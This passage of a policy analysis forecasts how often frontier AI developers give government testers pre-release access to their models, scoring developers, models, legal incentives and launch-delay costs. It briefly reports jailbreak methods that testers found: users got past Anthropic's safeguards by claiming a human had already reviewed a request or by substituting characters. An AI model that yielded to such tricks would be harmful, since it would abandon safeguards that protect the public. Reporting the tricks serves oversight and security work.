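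Government testing may add less legal exposure than the example implies. Frontier developers test their own models for dangerous capabilities, and a court can order them to produce those results too. A government finding adds exposure mainly when it reveals something the developer had missed, or when a jury trusts it more than the company's own reassurances. Refusing a test also carries legal risk. If most leading developers submit their models, the family's lawyer can ask why this one didn't, and juries often consider industry practice when they judge whether a company took reasonable care.

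An extra $4 million in expected costs would also have little effect on whether a company that earns billions gives access. Legal exposure is more likely to affect the details of access, such as which documents the developer supplies and whether it asks testers to report some findings orally.

Experts on AI and cybersecurity seem to consider the issue important. GAO's *AI and Cybersecurity* (2026) drew on a meeting of specialists from government, industry and universities, several of whom called insufficient data sharing a key challenge. According to Bureaucracy Times, the experts saw uncertainty about liability as a key reason for reluctance to share information about AI tools. Their informed opinion about what holds companies back can't replace a count of what companies do.

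### Could immunity shelter negligence?

A law that protected developers from their own test results could encourage them to release dangerous models. In the hospital example, the developer knew about the danger and released the model anyway, which is the kind of conduct negligence law exists to deter. If submitting a model for testing brought immunity from lawsuits over harm the model caused, a reckless developer would have a reason to submit its models and ignore the findings.

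But a law can protect the sharing without protecting the underlying conduct, as the 2015 Act already does. If a bank leaves its customers' records unsecured and criminals steal them, the bank can't escape a lawsuit by sending CISA the indicators afterwards. Under a similar law for AI, courts would dismiss suits over giving testers the model, such as one by a publisher whose contract barred the developer from passing its data to anyone else. The law would also preserve privilege for internal documents and exempt the findings from records requests, but the patient's family could still sue over the release.

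This reply works well for lawsuits over sharing but less well for the finding itself. Developers would like to keep the government's report out of court, and aviation has a precedent. The National Transportation Safety Board investigates plane crashes, and by law nobody can use its accident reports in a lawsuit for damages. Families still sue airlines, using flight data, maintenance records and witnesses. Someone harmed by AI might have less other evidence, because only the government can run some classified tests. Excluding the report could then remove the best evidence that the developer knew of the danger.

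Congress could keep the government's finding out of court only if the developer had fixed the problem before release and allowed testers to check the repair. In the numerical example, this would bring the family's chance of winning after an effective fix back down to 20% and cut the developer's expected cost from $1.5 million to $0.5 million. A developer that released the model unchanged would still face the full $6 million. Congress could also require a minimum period of access and a version with reduced safeguards, much as the 2015 Act requires companies to remove personal information before they qualify for immunity.

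Until Congress passes such a law, the missing protections should lower the forecast for deep access much more than the forecast for signing, since five developers have already signed agreements with CAISI without them. The earlier estimate of a 40% to 50% chance of deep access started from feedback on AIS, whose participants did have the Act's protection. Nobody has measured how much difference that protection made, so only a small correction seems justified, perhaps five percentage points, which lowers the range to 35% to 45%.

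## Scoring what developers have done since 2023

The estimates so far come mostly from the behavior of banks, utilities and defense contractors. They give a frontier developer a 75% to 80% chance of signing an access agreement. A developer that has signed has a 90% chance of supplying at least one major model before release in a given year, and a 35% to 45% chance of giving deep access to a model it supplies.

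Five of the six largest American developers have signed, and at least three of those five have supplied a model. Much less is publicly known about how long testers had the models or what else the developers gave them.

### From pledges to agreements

In July 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made voluntary promises to the Biden administration. Eight more companies joined them that September, and Apple became the sixteenth in July 2024, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2024). Under the White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies*, the first seven agreed to test their systems before release, partly through independent experts. The White House announced that the September group also promised to share information with governments about managing AI risks, including attempts to get around safeguards.

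None of these promises required a company to let a government use an unreleased model. A developer could keep them by hiring a consultancy to run the tests and sending officials advice on best practice. In November 2023, at the Bletchley Park summit in England, leading developers agreed in principle to government testing before release. But in April 2024, Politico reported that British testers were still waiting for pre-release access to most of the leading models.

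Anthropic and OpenAI signed their American agreements in August 2024, 13 months after the first pledges. The American and British institutes published joint pre-release tests of an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet in November and OpenAI's o1 in December. By supplying these models, both companies moved from enrolled to contributing within about four months.

### Did companies keep the 2023 promises?

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) checked all 16 companies. They divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company had tested its models internally or reported their limitations. For each of the 480 combinations of company and question, two researchers independently looked for evidence, counting only what the company itself had published by the end of 2024, not leaks or press reports.

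The two researchers agreed on 363 of the 480 scores, or 75.6%, and the whole team settled the rest. About half of the final answers were "yes", and two people guessing at random in those proportions would agree about half the time, so the agreement rate is less impressive than it sounds. Much of the disagreement came from the vague wording of the promises.

The average company scored 53%. The six highest scorers also turn out to have signed access agreements in almost exactly the order of their scores:

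| Company | Score on the 2023 promises | Agreement with CAISI |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83% | August 2024 |
| Anthropic | 80% | August 2024 |
| Google | 77% | May 2026 |
| Microsoft | 73% | May 2026 |
| Amazon | 67% | None announced |
| Meta | 67% | None as of June 2026 |

Part of this is circular, because OpenAI and Anthropic each earned a point for signing with the American institute. Removing that point lowers OpenAI to 80% and Anthropic to 77%, level with Google, so the pattern mostly holds. Companies that keep one voluntary promise seem more likely to keep others. xAI is an exception, since it made none of the 2023 promises but signed an access agreement in May 2026.

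Wang and colleagues found a similar pattern among the earlier signers. The seven companies that made the promises in July 2023 averaged 69%, and the eight that followed in September averaged 45%. Both groups had more than 15 months to produce evidence, so the earlier start probably doesn't explain the gap. Wang and colleagues suspect that the promises were closer to what the first group already did in its business. If access agreements work the same way, judging later signatories by the first two will overstate how cooperative the later ones are. This is less of a worry for Google and Microsoft, which scored nearly as well as the first two, than for xAI, which nobody scored.

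The lowest average was for protecting model weights. Eleven companies scored nothing, three scored two-thirds and the other two scored one-third:

- Average for all 16: (3 × 66.7% + 2 × 33.3%) ÷ 16 = 16.7%

Wang and colleagues give this average as 17% in their abstract but 22.9% in their results, and the individual scores support the lower figure. The scores measure what companies showed the public, which may be much less than what they did, so a low average doesn't mean that they guard their weights badly. Companies had mostly not promised to publish their security measures, and publishing the details can help a thief.

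For model access, the most useful part of the study is a group of four questions about sharing information:

| Question | Companies that met it |
|---|---|
| Belongs to a forum for sharing information | 16 of 16 (100%) |
| Shares information with other companies | 9 of 16 (56%) |
| Belongs to a forum that shares information on risks | 7 of 16 (44%) |
| Shares non-public information with government | 2 of 16 (13%) |

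All 16 companies met the first condition by joining the US AI Safety Institute Consortium, a large group run by NIST. Wang and colleagues found no evidence that companies used it to give the government anything that wasn't already public. The consortium therefore resembles AIS, with full enrollment and no visible contributions.

OpenAI and Anthropic were the two companies that met the last condition, through their agreements with the American institute. Because a signed agreement was enough to earn the point, the 13% is the share of companies that had enrolled in the one arrangement designed to give officials access to models, not a contribution rate.

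### The agreements of May 2026

Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed agreements with CAISI on May 5, 2026. CAISI had also renegotiated its agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI to reflect instructions from the commerce secretary and the administration's AI plan, according to NIST.

CAISI announced its total of more than 40 evaluations on the same day. The figure therefore covers the period when only Anthropic and OpenAI had agreements, so it isn't evidence that the three new signatories supply models. It averages about two evaluations a month over the 21 months since the first agreements, which is fast for a small agency, but it includes evaluations of models that were already public. UK AISI reported in December 2025 that it had evaluated more than 30 frontier systems since its founding, and that count isn't limited to pre-release tests either.

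Some of CAISI's work led developers to fix weaknesses in their products. Users could get past the safeguards on Anthropic's models by claiming that a human had already reviewed a request or by substituting characters in the text. Anthropic fixed these weaknesses after working with the agency, according to SecureWorld's *Major U.S. AI Labs Now Subject to Pre-Release Government Security Reviews* (2026). OpenAI reported in September 2025 that the agency had found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that carries out tasks on a computer, and that OpenAI had fixed them within a business day.

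Fixes like these are among the best public evidence of depth, since testers rarely find a new weakness in a model they have barely used. But they show only one kind of depth. Testers need a model with its safeguards on to look for ways around them, and one with its safeguards off to measure what it could do for a determined criminal. NIST reports that developers frequently supply models with safeguards off, but it doesn't name the developers. The timing of a test also matters. OpenAI says CAISI had early access to learn how ChatGPT Agent worked but attacked the product after its release.

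CAISI, the government agency that is party to these agreements, has changed a good deal. SecureWorld reports that Collin Burns, a former Anthropic and OpenAI researcher, lost his job as director after four days because White House officials objected to his ties to Anthropic. Chris Fall replaced him. In November 2026, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that CAISI officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office, which raised concerns about the agency's independence. A developer that signed in 2024 to work with NIST's technical staff may now wonder who else will see its results, but none of the five is known to have withdrawn.

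SecureWorld also described every major American developer as taking part by May 2026, which overlooked Meta. *US demands Meta oversight as defense conflict escalates* (Kuo, 2026) reported that in June Meta was the only major American developer without a formal agreement, and that its policy team was in tense negotiations with the Commerce Department. *The US is pressing Meta to let it review its AI* (Stanciuc, 2026) also reported that the administration was pressing Meta to submit its models. The quotation in the title of *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'* (Hale, 2026), published the same day, suggests that a deal was close. No announcement seems to have followed by early December.

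Meta's position suggests that a small industry can't always shame every member into joining. Meta was conspicuous and officials wanted its signature, yet it held out for at least seven weeks after the others had signed. It may have signed since without an announcement, but the record should show it as not enrolled until someone confirms that.

### A framework that outsiders can't score

The administration designed a separate scheme under Executive Order 14409 and finalized it in August 2026. *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reports that officials went through the framework on August 4 with companies including Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic, and some smaller firms. Attendance doesn't show that a company enrolled, and nobody has published a list of those that agreed to take part.

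The White House planned to share the details of its AI framework only with participating companies, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps*, so companies that officials hadn't invited couldn't read the terms they might later want to accept. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations wrote on X that the country couldn't regulate such an important technology through "secret, voluntary rules".

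Keeping part of the framework secret may be justified. A published threshold for dangerous cyber skills could help a hostile government judge its own models, and the order requires the test to be classified. But rules on confidentiality, staff access and the length of a review reveal little about how to attack a computer. Keeping these rules secret makes it harder for smaller developers to prepare and stops outsiders from checking whether a participant met the terms.

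The exclusion of open models affects who should count as a non-participant. Sources briefed on the White House meetings told Axios that nothing in the framework should be read as restricting open models after release. A company that publishes its models' weights was never invited to take part in this scheme, so its absence isn't a refusal. It could still sign an agreement with CAISI, which, as far as we know, doesn't exclude open models.

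The exclusion also removes open models, for which testing before release matters most. If officials find a serious problem in a closed model after launch, the developer can change it or turn it off, but nobody can recall open weights that thousands of people have downloaded. The administration may have judged that open models are less capable, or that it had little hope of controlling them.

### Washington asks to go first

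In September 2026, the White House asked Anthropic and OpenAI not to share new models with UK AISI until American officials had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026), which draws on reporting by Politico. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg. The stated aim was to make sure American systems were secure before developers shared the models with partners.

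Anthropic had already withheld Claude Mythos 5.1 from the British testers. It announced that only a set of American organizations could use the model and that it was working with the government to extend access to others. UK AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged that the institute had not had access.

The evidence is less clear for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, which the companies launched on September 22, two days before Politico's report. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) says Anthropic had declined to submit a model to UK AISI for the second time in a month. But it relies on Politico's report, which neither company had confirmed. Anthropic declined to comment to Politico, and OpenAI declined to comment to Bloomberg. These three models should therefore be scored as "unconfirmed".

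Anthropic seems to have withheld Mythos 5.1 from UK AISI because the US government objected to sharing it, and may itself have been willing to give access. This differs from ordinary free-riding, though UK AISI still didn't get the model. Its testing scheme already depended on the developer's consent and now seems to need the US government's as well.

The Americans asked only to go first, but that may be enough to exclude the British from pre-release testing. If a developer allows 30 days between finishing a model and launching it, and American officials use 20, British testers get at most ten. If the Americans use all 30, the British start on launch day, and their work no longer counts as a pre-release test. The two institutes could avoid this by testing together, as they did in 2024, but American officials would have to give up going first.

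A senior administration official told Politico that "this has been our policy with every new frontier model that comes out". If so, American testers should have received every major model first. But leading developers routinely gave UK AISI models before release, which is hard to reconcile with a long-standing policy, and the official may have been describing a recent practice as an old one. The forecast now needs separate probabilities for participation in the American and British schemes, because a developer could have a perfect record in one and a poor record in the other without having changed its attitude to testing.

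### The September accord

On September 29, the chief executives or other leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed an accord with President Trump. It has four parts, according to the detailed account in Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026):

1. Each company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and after release.
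2. An internal team checks that this monitoring works.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator checks it too.
4. A committee of independent board members receives the reports and makes sure that the company fixes any problems.

The accord does not commit the signatories to giving a government access to a model before release. The third part comes closest, because a company could conceivably ask CAISI to be its outside evaluator. But the company could also choose a private firm, and the evaluator's job is to check the company's controls, which it might do by reading logs and interviewing staff without testing an unreleased model. The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to update safety standards, and accepted that Congress might one day turn the four steps into law.

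Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI signed both the accord and agreements with CAISI. Microsoft has a CAISI agreement but did not sign the accord, while Meta and Nvidia signed the accord but have no announced agreement with CAISI. Signing one is therefore a poor guide to whether a company has signed the other.

Some of the steps were things the companies already did or had promised before, as Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, noted. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told reporters it was only "a start", according to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. The 2023 promises suggest how much follow-through to expect. Wang and colleagues scored five of the six signatories, all except xAI:

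- Average of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia: (83.3% + 80.0% + 76.7% + 66.7% + 50.0%) ÷ 5 = 71%

The accord at first had no deadlines, a weakness it shared with the 2023 promises. In December, the six companies agreed to set up the internal team, hire the auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by December 31, 2026, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). By January 31, 2027, they are to have minimum standards for those controls, and they aim to hold a board committee meeting. The promises remain voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing any work. If the companies announce their hires, anyone can check on January 1 whether each of the six has hired an auditor. That will test voluntary promises to this administration more clearly than anything available so far, though it won't test model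 access.

### A score for each developer

The table below uses the same participation scale as for AIS. "Signed" means the developer signed an agreement with CAISI, and a model counts as supplied only if a government received it before release.

| Developer | Signed | Supplied before release | Depth | Repeated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | August 2024, later renegotiated | Yes | Partly known: work with testers led to fixes | Yes, but withheld Mythos 5.1 from UK AISI |
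| OpenAI | August 2024, later renegotiated | Yes | Partly known: testers found flaws, apparently after release | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | May 2026 | Yes | Unconfirmed | Only one named model since signing |
| Microsoft | May 2026 | Probably, but no named model | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |
| xAI | May 2026 | Probably, but no named model | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |
| Meta | No, as of June 2026 | No known case | – | – |
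| Nvidia | None announced | No known case | – | – |
| DeepSeek and Z.ai | None announced | No known case; CAISI tests the published weights | – | – |

The entries for Microsoft and xAI rely on Kuo's report that Meta's rivals had "quietly complied" with the request for access. This could mean that they had handed over models or only that they had signed. Possibly neither company launched a major model between signing in May and Kuo's report in June. If so, the lack of named models would not be evidence about their willingness to give access.

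DeepSeek and Z.ai are Chinese companies, so they are unsurprisingly absent from an American national-security scheme. The table includes them because their models compete with the other developers' models, and because CAISI's evaluations of them could otherwise be mistaken for participation. A developer that publishes its weights makes its model easy to test after release, but gives officials no warning beforehand.

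How high the signing rate is depends on which companies count as frontier developers:

- The five signatories and Meta: 5 ÷ 6 = 83%
- The same six plus Amazon and Nvidia: 5 ÷ 8 = 63%

The cyber-based estimate of 75% to 80% falls between the two. This is reassuring but weak confirmation, because counting one company differently would change the first figure by 17 percentage points. This record also doesn't justify giving Meta a 75% to 80% chance of signing. The companies most willing to sign have already done so, and ignoring that would repeat the Defense Department's mistake with its contractors.

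### Model by model

Scoring participation by company hides how often a company doesn't submit a model for government testing. For models released since early 2025, the most useful sources are system cards, which developers publish to describe a model's abilities and testing. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, reports that the American and British institutes jointly tested the model before release. For 2026, Forlini gives some information about four models, and the September reports cover four more.

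| Model | American testers | UK AISI | Length of test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | Before release | Before release | Unconfirmed |
| Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 (withdrawn June 2026) | Worked with Anthropic while the models were off the market | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |
| GPT-5.6 (July 2026) | Before release | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber (July 2026) | Before release | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |
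| Claude Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) | Unconfirmed | Withheld | – |
| Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna (September 2026) | Asked to test first; outcome unconfirmed | Reportedly withheld | – |

The evidence for the two "before release" entries in 2026 is weaker than it appears in the table. Google said that it had made Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber available to the government before release, but its statement doesn't make clear what officials did with the model. Forlini reports that the government "worked closely" with OpenAI before the debut of GPT-5.6. Officials could have done that partly through meetings and documents, although it would be odd for them to work closely on a model they couldn't use.

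Mythos 5 and Fable 5 don't fit either category. In June the government effectively took them off the market by applying export controls, then worked with Anthropic to strengthen the models' security before they returned. Officials examined the models after the first release and before the second, and Anthropic had little choice. Counting this as a voluntary pre-release test would overstate Anthropic's willingness to cooperate. A forecaster should record it separately, as an example of what may happen when a government decides not to rely on consent.

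That leaves eight models from 2026 and a very wide range for the share that American testers received before release:

- Confirmed: 2 ÷ 8 = 25%
- If American officials also tested the four September models first: 6 ÷ 8 = 75%
- If they had also tested Mythos 5 and Fable 5 before their original release: 8 ÷ 8 = 100%

The eight are also a biased sample, because reporters wrote about them after something had happened between the developer and a government. A launch without any such contact would probably be missing. Calculating a proper rate would mean listing every major release, then checking each system card for a named government tester and a date. A card that mentions "external experts" without naming them should count as unconfirmed.

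The length of testing is harder to find than the names of the testers. The executive order lets the government ask for up to 30 days, and Axios reported that the framework also provides for a 30-day review, but neither shows how much time the government actually gets. A developer could settle the question by stating in each system card when testers received the model and when they finished.

### Why these rates are higher than in the cyber programs

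Despite the gaps, developers with access agreements clearly contribute more often than members of the open cyber programs did:

- AIS in 2018: 3.6%
- The COVID-19 Cyber Threat Coalition in 2020: 6.4%
- CAISI signatories known to have supplied a model: 3 ÷ 5 = 60%
- CAISI signatories, if Microsoft and xAI have supplied models too: 5 ÷ 5 = 100%

The comparison slightly favors the developers, because their figure covers everything since August 2024 and the AIS figure covers a single year. The difference in time periods can't explain a gap this large. AIS had nine contributors in 2018 and would have needed more than 150 to reach 60%.

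All 16 companies that made the 2023 promises, including OpenAI and Anthropic, joined a broad government consortium, but there is no visible sign that they shared anything confidential through it. When OpenAI and Anthropic signed individual agreements with the same agency, they handed over unreleased models within months. Since the companies and the agency were the same, the difference in what they shared probably comes from the terms. This is evidence against the idea that AI developers share because they are more public-spirited, or more worried about their product, than the average company.

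A company could join the consortium and attend meetings without having to share any particular information. But an access agreement names one developer and exists to obtain access to its model. If the developer supplies no model, the agreement has no purpose, and officials know who is responsible. CRISP, the program in which utilities attach a monitoring device to their networks, is similar because a utility can hardly join without contributing. This similarity supports giving CRISP much more weight than AIS in the forecast.

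The figures also come from different kinds of sources. DHS OIG's auditors asked CISA how many AIS participants had contributed, so their figure accounts for participants that contributed nothing. No comparable public audit of CAISI seems to exist. Outsiders rely on developers, officials and reporters, who have their own reasons to mention one test and not another. The 60% would be too low if developers kept quiet about classified tests, and too high if they described short briefings as cooperation. NIST has said that it evaluated models that were still unreleased, which suggests that at least some contributions never become public.

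With only five signatories, even a perfect record would leave some doubt. A standard correction for small samples, Laplace's rule of succession, adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure:

- If three of five have supplied a model: (3 + 1) ÷ (5 + 2) = 57%
- If all five have: (5 + 1) ÷ (5 + 2) = 86%

The second figure is probably closer to the truth, because Microsoft and xAI have had only seven months and nobody has reported a refusal. The earlier 90% estimate for supplying at least one model a year now looks slightly too high, and 85% seems more reasonable until either company names a model it supplied.

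The estimate for deep access should stay at 35% to 45%. The repairs at Anthropic and OpenAI show that testers sometimes get enough access to find flaws the developers had missed. But companies are more likely to publicize a test that ended in a successful repair than one in which officials ran out of time, and nobody outside the agreements can count how often officials ran out of time.

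## Weighing commercial and political pressure

Companies that joined AIS risked little by sending indicators and faced little penalty for sending none. AI developers risk more either way. A government review can delay the launch of a product worth billions of dollars, and poor relations with officials can lead to a product being taken off the market, as happened to Anthropic in June 2026.

### What 30 days could cost

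OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November 2026, according to Fortune's *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating* (December 2026). Customers keep paying for existing models during a review, so OpenAI would lose only the extra sales that the new model would have brought in. Suppose a new model raises revenue by 10%:

- Extra revenue per day: 10% × $50 billion ÷ 365 = $13.7 million
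- Extra revenue over 30 days: 30 × $13.7 million = $411 million

That is about 0.8% of a year's revenue. The assumed 10% may be too high, since OpenAI's revenue was roughly flat in the two months after it launched two GPT-6 models in September. But a new model may also keep customers who would otherwise have left, which wouldn't show up as growth. The loss in profit would be smaller than $411 million, because OpenAI would save the cost of running the model for those customers.

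Developers may worry more about losing their lead. METR, a research group that measures what AI models can do, tracks the length of software tasks that models complete half the time, measured by how long the tasks take a skilled person. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (November 2026), it found that this length, called the time horizon, doubles about every 3.6 months, or 110 days:

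- Growth in 30 days: 2^(30 ÷ 110) = 1.21, or 21%

If competitors' models keep improving on trend, they will be able to handle tasks about 21% longer by the end of a 30-day review. A developer that was two months ahead when the review began would be only one month ahead at launch.

The permitted length of a review therefore matters a great deal. Some industry officials had wanted 14 days instead of the 90 in the May draft of the order, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

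| Delay to launch | Revenue lost, assuming a 10% uplift | Growth in time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 10 days | $137 million | 7% |
| 14 days | $192 million | 9% |
| 30 days | $411 million | 21% |
| 90 days | $1.2 billion | 77% |

These are the costs if the developer would otherwise have launched on the first day of the review. But developers spend the last weeks before a launch testing safeguards and preparing computers for new customers, and officials can test the model at the same time. If 20 of the 30 days overlap with this work, the launch is delayed by only ten days, which costs $137 million instead of $411 million. The law firm Skadden advised developers in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* (2026) to consider whether their timelines should allow for a review.

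GPT-5.6 gives some idea of how much government access can overlap with a developer's own testing. OpenAI had been previewing the model to the government for a month when it gave about 20 approved companies access on June 26, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). It launched the model publicly 13 days later, on July 9. *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026) reported that OpenAI had already planned two more weeks of its own security testing before the launch. The government's request may therefore have delayed the launch very little, and by at most about 13 days.

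A review would burden a developer much more if its own staff couldn't use the model during the review. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*, interprets one account of the August framework as imposing this restriction, though the restriction may apply only to government employees. Developers use unreleased models in their own work, so a ban on internal use could slow down the next model as well as delay the current one.

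Signing an agreement does not by itself delay a release, so the prospect of delay is a weak reason to refuse. It is a stronger reason to limit the depth of access, because a developer under pressure from competitors can save days by supplying the model late or asking testers to finish early.

### The export controls on Fable

Anthropic released two versions of the same model on June 9, 2026, a week after President Trump signed Executive Order 14409. Claude Fable 5 was for the public and had strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic offered it only to a small group of trusted partners.

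Researchers at Amazon then found a way around some of Fable's safeguards, and the government learned of their report. On the evening of June 12, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off access for all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it turned both models off for everyone. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, described the order as the first known use of American export-control powers of this kind.

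The two sides disagree about what led to the export controls. A senior official blamed Anthropic's "recklessness", according to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (2026), and a source familiar with the calls said the company had dismissed officials' concerns. A source close to Anthropic replied that officials gave no details on the first call and only asked the company to take Fable down within 90 minutes. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic reported that several weaker models could find the same software flaws that Fable had found in Amazon's test. If so, the bypass gave attackers little they didn't already have, but Anthropic had an obvious interest in reaching that conclusion.

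Commerce lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable returned the next day, after 19 days offline. In exchange, Anthropic agreed to look for and fix security risks, report malicious activity, and cooperate with the government on protocols for these and future models. Commerce Secretary Lutnick warned in a letter that the department could reimpose the controls if Anthropic failed to keep these commitments, according to the German broadcaster DW.

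Anthropic had not refused the government access. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the company wrote that the US government and UK AISI had both helped to test Fable's safeguards in the weeks before launch. This raises the number of 2026 models that American testers are confirmed to have examined before release from two to three of the eight on record, or 38%.

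The controls therefore weren't a penalty for withholding a model, but they are still relevant to access. Several sources told Fox Business that officials had presented Fable's release as the first test case for the new order. Afterwards, Anthropic promised designated government partners expanded early access to its most capable models and their safeguards, technical staff to work with the testers, and computing power for their research. Anthropic described some of this as a continuation of earlier work, so the controls don't explain all of it. But the company had good reason to offer more when its main product had just returned from a forced absence.

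Other developers might see access as insurance against a similar order. Suppose a review delays a launch by ten days and an export order takes a model offline for 19. If a day of delay costs the developer as much as a day offline, the review is worthwhile as insurance only if it lowers the chance of an order by more than 53 percentage points (10 ÷ 19). If a day offline costs three times as much, because customers have already built the model into their products, the threshold falls to 18 points. Fable's pre-release testing didn't prevent an order, so a developer that wants protection probably also needs to respond quickly to officials after launch.

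### Federal contracts

Procurement has been a powerful way to make companies report cyberattacks. A contract clause requires about 72,000 defense contractors and subcontractors to report incidents (Poireault, 2026, *US: Critical Infrastructure Braces for New Cyber Reporting Rules*). By comparison, the Defense Department's voluntary sharing program had about 1,000 members in 2024. If agencies refused to buy AI from developers that withheld their models from testers, developers that wanted government business would have a clear reason to take part.

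There is little evidence that agencies are using procurement to press developers for pre-release access. Zafar (2026), in *Anthropic Restores Claude Mythos and Fable Access*, notes that the Pentagon had flagged Anthropic as a supply-chain risk before the export controls began. A company with that label could lose defense business, but the label did not necessarily lead to the controls, and nothing connects it to a dispute over testing. No published federal contract seems to require pre-release access. Procurement could become a source of pressure, but for now it should carry little weight in the forecast.

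### Who gets the model first

Developers could benefit from helping officials choose a covered model's trusted partners, as Executive Order 14409 allows. Officials might introduce a developer to banks and utilities that need help with their defenses, and those early users might become paying customers. The officials' involvement could also protect the developer from blame if a partner misused the model.

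However, a list of approved customers restricts a developer that wants to sell to everyone on the first day. OpenAI proposed customers for the GPT-5.6 preview, and the government gave feedback on them. OpenAI agreed to this but said it didn't want such a process to become the "long-term default". Anthropic had less to lose from official involvement with Mythos 5 because it had already chosen to limit that model to trusted partners. The trusted-partner clause should therefore attract mainly developers that already planned a narrow release.

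Smaller developers worry that they won't be able to take part. Only a handful of companies were present when officials presented the August framework. According to Nolan, even companies that work with open weights were unsure whether they could submit a model. Without knowing the rules, a smaller company can't weigh the customers it may lose if it is excluded against the earlier launch it gets by skipping the review.

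Secrecy also makes favoritism hard to rule out. *The White House's Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation* (Londoño, 2026), written for the libertarian Cato Institute, argues that outsiders can't tell whether a company passed testing because its model was safe or because it had friends in the administration. Developers might reasonably have the same worry about their competitors.

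The large developers seem to have been less reluctant. Nolan reported that the companies at the August meeting had agreed to the arrangement, and an article excerpted by the AI Now Institute, a policy research group, lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Meta, Google and Nvidia as participants. If the list is right, Meta and Nvidia joined the White House scheme without having announced agreements with CAISI. Neither account identifies a signed document, so Meta and Nvidia are better described as "reportedly enrolled".

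### How cyber reporting became mandatory

After the 2015 Act, two major attacks showed how much officials still depended on victims to come forward. In December 2020, a security company revealed that hackers had used SolarWinds software to enter government and corporate networks. In May 2021, ransomware led to the shutdown of the Colonial Pipeline, which carries fuel to much of the East Coast. Congress passed the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) in March 2022.

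Under CIRCIA, companies and other organizations in critical industries will have to report serious cyber incidents to CISA within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24. One security executive told Poireault that about 316,000 organizations would have to comply, roughly 3,000 times the number enrolled in AIS in 2024. CISA will be able to subpoena those that don't report and refer them to the Justice Department. The law also shields the reports from public-records requests and from use as evidence in enforcement actions. Companies that report under this mandate will therefore get protections that AI developers don't have when they volunteer a model.

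But these duties don't begin until CISA publishes its final rule, so four and a half years after Congress passed the law, nobody had been required to file a report under it. CISA missed a legal deadline in October 2025 and then a target of May 2026. The government set another target for September 2026 and had given no update by September 28.

CIRCIA shows that Congress is willing to replace a voluntary approach with a mandatory one, but the change can be very slow. AI developers launch several models a year, so a duty that might begin in 2031 gives a developer only a weak reason to give testers access to its next model. The export order on Fable, however, took effect the same day, so a developer trying to avoid trouble in the next few months has more reason to worry about the Commerce Department than about Congress.

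CIRCIA doesn't seem to have brought companies back to voluntary sharing either. AIS enrollment fell from 135 to 88 in the year after the law passed. Joining AIS wouldn't have excused a company from the new reporting duty, so the drop isn't surprising. The threat of a law encourages companies to volunteer only if they believe volunteering could prevent or soften it. Five AI developers can believe this more easily than thousands of companies could.

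### The bills in Congress

As of early December 2026, three proposals would regulate frontier AI, and none is law. All three would let the government block dangerous models, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). They differ in how officials or auditors would gain access to a company and who would pay if a model caused harm.

| Proposal | Status | Access | Liability |
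|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Introduced in July, later revised | Licensed auditors in the July version; federal evaluations in the revision | Unclear for developers; a June draft gave auditors immunity |
| MONITOR Act | Introduced on December 3 | Government approval before an advanced model's release | Unclear |
| SAFE AI Act | Outline released on November 19; not yet introduced | Government evaluators inside companies | Developers liable for models' unintended actions against third parties; civil penalties for violations |

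Both the FRONTIER Act and the June draft that preceded it rely on outside auditors. Under the Act, large developers would have to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, and the Commerce Department would license and oversee outside organizations to check the developers' work, according to Office of Rep. Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section-by-Section* (2026). The June draft would have given auditors "sufficient access to company materials" and had them report to CAISI, according to the same office's *GAAIA Discussion Draft Section-by-Section*. It also would have protected auditors from claims over losses caused by models they had audited. This would encourage auditors to take the work, but it wouldn't reduce a developer's own risk of a lawsuit.

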